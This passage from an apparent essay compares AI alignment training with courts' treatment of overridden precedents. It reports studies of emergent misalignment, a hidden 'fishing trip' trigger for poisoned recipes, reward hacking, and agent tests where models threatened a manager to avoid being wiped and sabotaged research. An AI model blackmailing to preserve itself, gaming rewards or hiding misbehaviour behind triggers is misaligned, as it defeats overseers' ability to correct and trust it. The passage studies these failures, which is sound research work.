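Mixing good and bad examples from the start worked much less well. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned, but with the Python template, 22.3% were. In another experiment, the researchers used recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if they also contained fish. A model trained on 20% poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers when a user said he was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when he said he was bored on a fishing trip.

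Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad examples both by shifting its behavior generally and by linking the bad behavior to features of the prompt, such as a code template or the word "fish". Good examples reduce the general shift but may leave the link in place. This hypothesis would explain why a model can pass a standard test but fail the same test with a few words changed.

### Training on actions and on reasons

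Anthropic's later study, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), deals with a different source of bad behavior. In one of Anthropic's fictional tests, a model that handles a company's email learns that a manager is about to wipe the model and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues concluded that the reward had mostly not encouraged such conduct by accident. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools, and they think that in agent work the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

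To fix this, the researchers trained the model on similar dilemmas. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and used about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined to act unethically. For a second version, they generated the replies with instructions asking for openness, respect for rules and deference to human decisions, then removed the instructions before training. In these replies, the AI still declined, but it usually discussed the ethics of its choice too.

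In a third set of examples, which had little in common with the test, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice without using any tools. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after each kind of training, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Sizes are in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes.

| Additional training | Size | Misaligned conduct |
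|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI declines and discusses the ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covered a wider range of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misalignment in the audit. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes the remaining misalignment harder to detect. Of the models they compared, the one trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior in the audit.

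Anthropic had trained one of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the test-like dilemmas. That model almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

The drop from 15% to 3% is good evidence that showing the right action is not enough, since the AI declined in both sets of examples. It is less clear that the stated reasons caused the drop, because the added instructions also made the replies more open and more deferential, and either change might have helped. In the last step of preparing the advice examples, Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misaligned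 conduct was 19% instead of 1%, so most of the benefit came from the content of the replies, and the advice format had little effect alone.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Varying the practice situations also helped a little. When the researchers added tool descriptions to chat tasks that did not need them, the model improved faster on the agentic tests. The researchers do not claim that any of these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack on tasks that reward it.

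Seven months later, in December 2026, the problem was still open at the same company. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is the judgment of a team that studies the inner workings of Anthropic's models, and it includes no rate to compare with the figures above.

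### When narrow training spreads

Emergent misalignment is strong evidence that narrow training can have broad effects, since the model was trained only to write insecure code. Researchers at OpenAI asked whether good conduct can spread the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with realistic conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared it with a model that had received the same amount of ordinary training.

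The model with the new conversations did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty gains and three losses were statistically significant. In a stricter test, all the added conversations were about health, yet the model improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of reward hacking in code.

This is hard to reconcile with any general claim that corrections affect only the situations they were trained on. The lessons from the conversations may have spread so well because the conversations were difficult. Each involved a conflict of values, pressure from the user or uncertain facts, and the reward was based on criteria written for that case, so a model could not score well by learning one phrase or one refusal. Anthropic's advice examples were difficult in a similar way.

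OpenAI's result also concerns a somewhat different question, because Jagadeesh and colleagues were mainly strengthening good conduct, whereas researchers in Anthropic's 2025 study tried to remove a habit that training had rewarded. An average over many evaluations can also rise while misconduct persists in a particular context. For example, the model trained on poisonous fish recipes looked normal on standard questions. However, when the OpenAI researchers later tried to corrupt their model by training it to give unsafe medical answers, its behavior deteriorated less than the comparison model's.

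Jose and Stastny directly tested whether a model's existing contrary association matters. They started from a known remedy, *inoculation prompting*, in which training includes an instruction that reward hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat on the tests, but the instruction removes the reason to associate cheating with a generally bad character, and the model usually does not become broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's 2025 study.

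Jose and Stastny wanted to achieve the same thing in advance, without controlling the later training. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. By every direct measure, the model learned the lesson. It approved of reward hacking when asked, and still did when the researchers argued with it. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. On a scale where higher is worse, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

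Documents worked much better when they did not have to override an existing association. The researchers wrote another set linking reward hacking with particular ethical views that the model had not previously connected with it. Models that read these documents and then learned to cheat adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association that guides later learning, but do not easily override one that is already there. They tested one model and ran each condition four or five times, so larger models or different documents might give another result.

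Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, that training a model on documents first can change what it learns from later examples. A model spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave. Two models could end up with different values after identical fine-tuning if they had first been trained on documents about different specs. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after later training in reasoning, and that neither good nor bad documents made much difference on realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues found a lasting benefit with other documents and other models, and nobody has yet explained why the results differ.

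These experiments suggest that training spreads furthest when a general trait is the simplest explanation for all the examples and the model has no strong opposing habit. A correction is less likely to spread if its examples share some feature, such as the chat format, that separates them from the situations where the model still misbehaves. It also has less effect if it must break a connection the model already makes. There are too few studies to say how much each condition matters.

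The economics paper *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) examines what a trainer should do when only part of a lesson carries over. It models an agent that does as it was taught in the situations it trained on, but elsewhere follows its own preferences, which the training has shifted. In this model, the best training usually *over-corrects*. For example, a firm that wants its staff to be somewhat more cautious everywhere, but can train them only at the sales desk, should teach them to be more cautious there than it would otherwise like. But if the trainer judges the outcome by a more pessimistic standard, correcting too little or not training at all can be better.

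### The comparison with courts

Legal scholars and computer scientists have compared AI training with lawmaking. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) examine a method in which developers write principles in ordinary language, a model uses them to judge responses, and training adjusts the weights accordingly. They liken these steps to legislation, adjudication and enforcement, and worry that models interpret the same vague principle differently. In tests on 5,000 scenarios, models agreed more often after the researchers clarified the rules or told them how to interpret the rules.

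He and colleagues count the duty to follow precedent among the safeguards that courts have and AI training lacks. But this duty can also lead to shadow precedents by keeping a repudiated interpretation in use. The comparison between shadow precedents and retrained models is an analogy that no experiment has tested. It is useful only where the two have similar causes or call for similar remedies.

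For both models and courts, a correction worked better when it addressed the reasoning behind a result as well as the result itself. Training on the right action alone left Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaving in 15% of tests, and adding ethical reasoning reduced this to about 3%. Citations to an overridden decision also fell much further when Congress denounced the Court's reading than when it only updated a policy. But when Congress denounces a reading, it tells judges to stop using a rationale that they can look up. The replies that Kutasov and colleagues used gave the model a better pattern to follow, without refuting whatever had led it to blackmail.

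The documents in *Shallow Beliefs* were closer to a denunciation because they directly contradicted the old association, and they failed even though the model endorsed them. Similarly, the Colorado judge in *Morgan* quoted the new disability test and then set out the old one. Anyone could see the contradiction by reading his opinion, but Jose and Stastny found the model's only by training it further and observing its behavior.

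Courts and models also differ in what counts as a neighboring case. A judge hearing an age discrimination claim knows that she is applying a different statute from Title VII, and the lawyers can argue about whether the difference matters. For a model, whether a correction applies may depend on a feature that nobody would think relevant. For example, a model can learn from its training data to apply a correction except when a question mentions a fishing trip, but no lawyer would argue that Congress's rejection of *Gilbert* had such an exception.

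Narrow amendments and narrow training sets often begin as responses to a specific problem. Congress wrote about seniority after *Lorance* because the case was about seniority, and Anthropic first trained on dilemmas like the ones its model had failed. Both corrections worked on the point they covered, but they can fail elsewhere for different reasons. A judge may treat what Congress left out as evidence that it approved of the old rule, so a narrow override can strengthen the old reasoning. A model need not infer anything from what its developers left out. Its conduct in agent work may stay the same because the training included no examples that would change it.

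Under Widiss's proposed presumption, judges would know in advance to read an override as rejecting the old reasoning. The nearest equivalent for models is Li and colleagues' finding that what a model read earlier changed the lesson it took from the same examples. This finding is encouraging for developers who can prepare a model before it learns a bad habit. But judges need the presumption after a court has already adopted the bad reading, and in the corresponding situation for models, Jose and Stastny's documents made things worse.

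Returning to what came before is not always an improvement, either. The Supreme Court could discard *Patterson* in 2008 because earlier decisions had already allowed retaliation claims. But if Kutasov and colleagues are right about blackmail, the problem arose because the model was already relying on something older than its safety training.

The analogy fails most clearly on duty, because a retrained model has no obligation to follow the old lesson, just as an edited model has none to follow the old fact. Widiss's rule that an overridden interpretation should no longer bind lower courts therefore has no counterpart for retrained models.

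Congress can make its repudiation of a decision more explicit to judges by naming the decision. When it named *Sutton* and *Toyota* in order to reject them, citations to both fell steeply. With a model, mentioning the unwanted behavior can backfire. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no instruction, most of the models rarely or never gave Hitler's name when asked their names. Some often did when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The words this instruction shared with the original apparently mattered more than its opposite meaning, though the effect varied greatly between training runs.

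Courts also have nothing like emergent misalignment. A model that learned to write insecure code went on to give dangerous medical advice, although no argument connects the two. A court that misreads a statute on seniority may extend the mistake to pay or to age discrimination, because the reasons in its opinion seem to apply there too, but the mistake does not lead it to decide murder trials dishonestly.

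Finally, researchers need different methods to detect the old lesson in courts and in models. Judges publish their reasons, so Widiss could find opinions that relied on *Gilbert* and read why. A model's written reasoning is a less dependable record. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

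Unlike legal scholars, who cannot rerun a lawsuit, developers can test a model again with a single word changed. Dubiński and colleagues asked a model each question 100 times, with and without a reference to fishing, and could attribute the difference in its answers to the wording. They knew to try fishing because they had written the recipes. A developer who does not know which bad examples are in the training data would have to guess which words to test.
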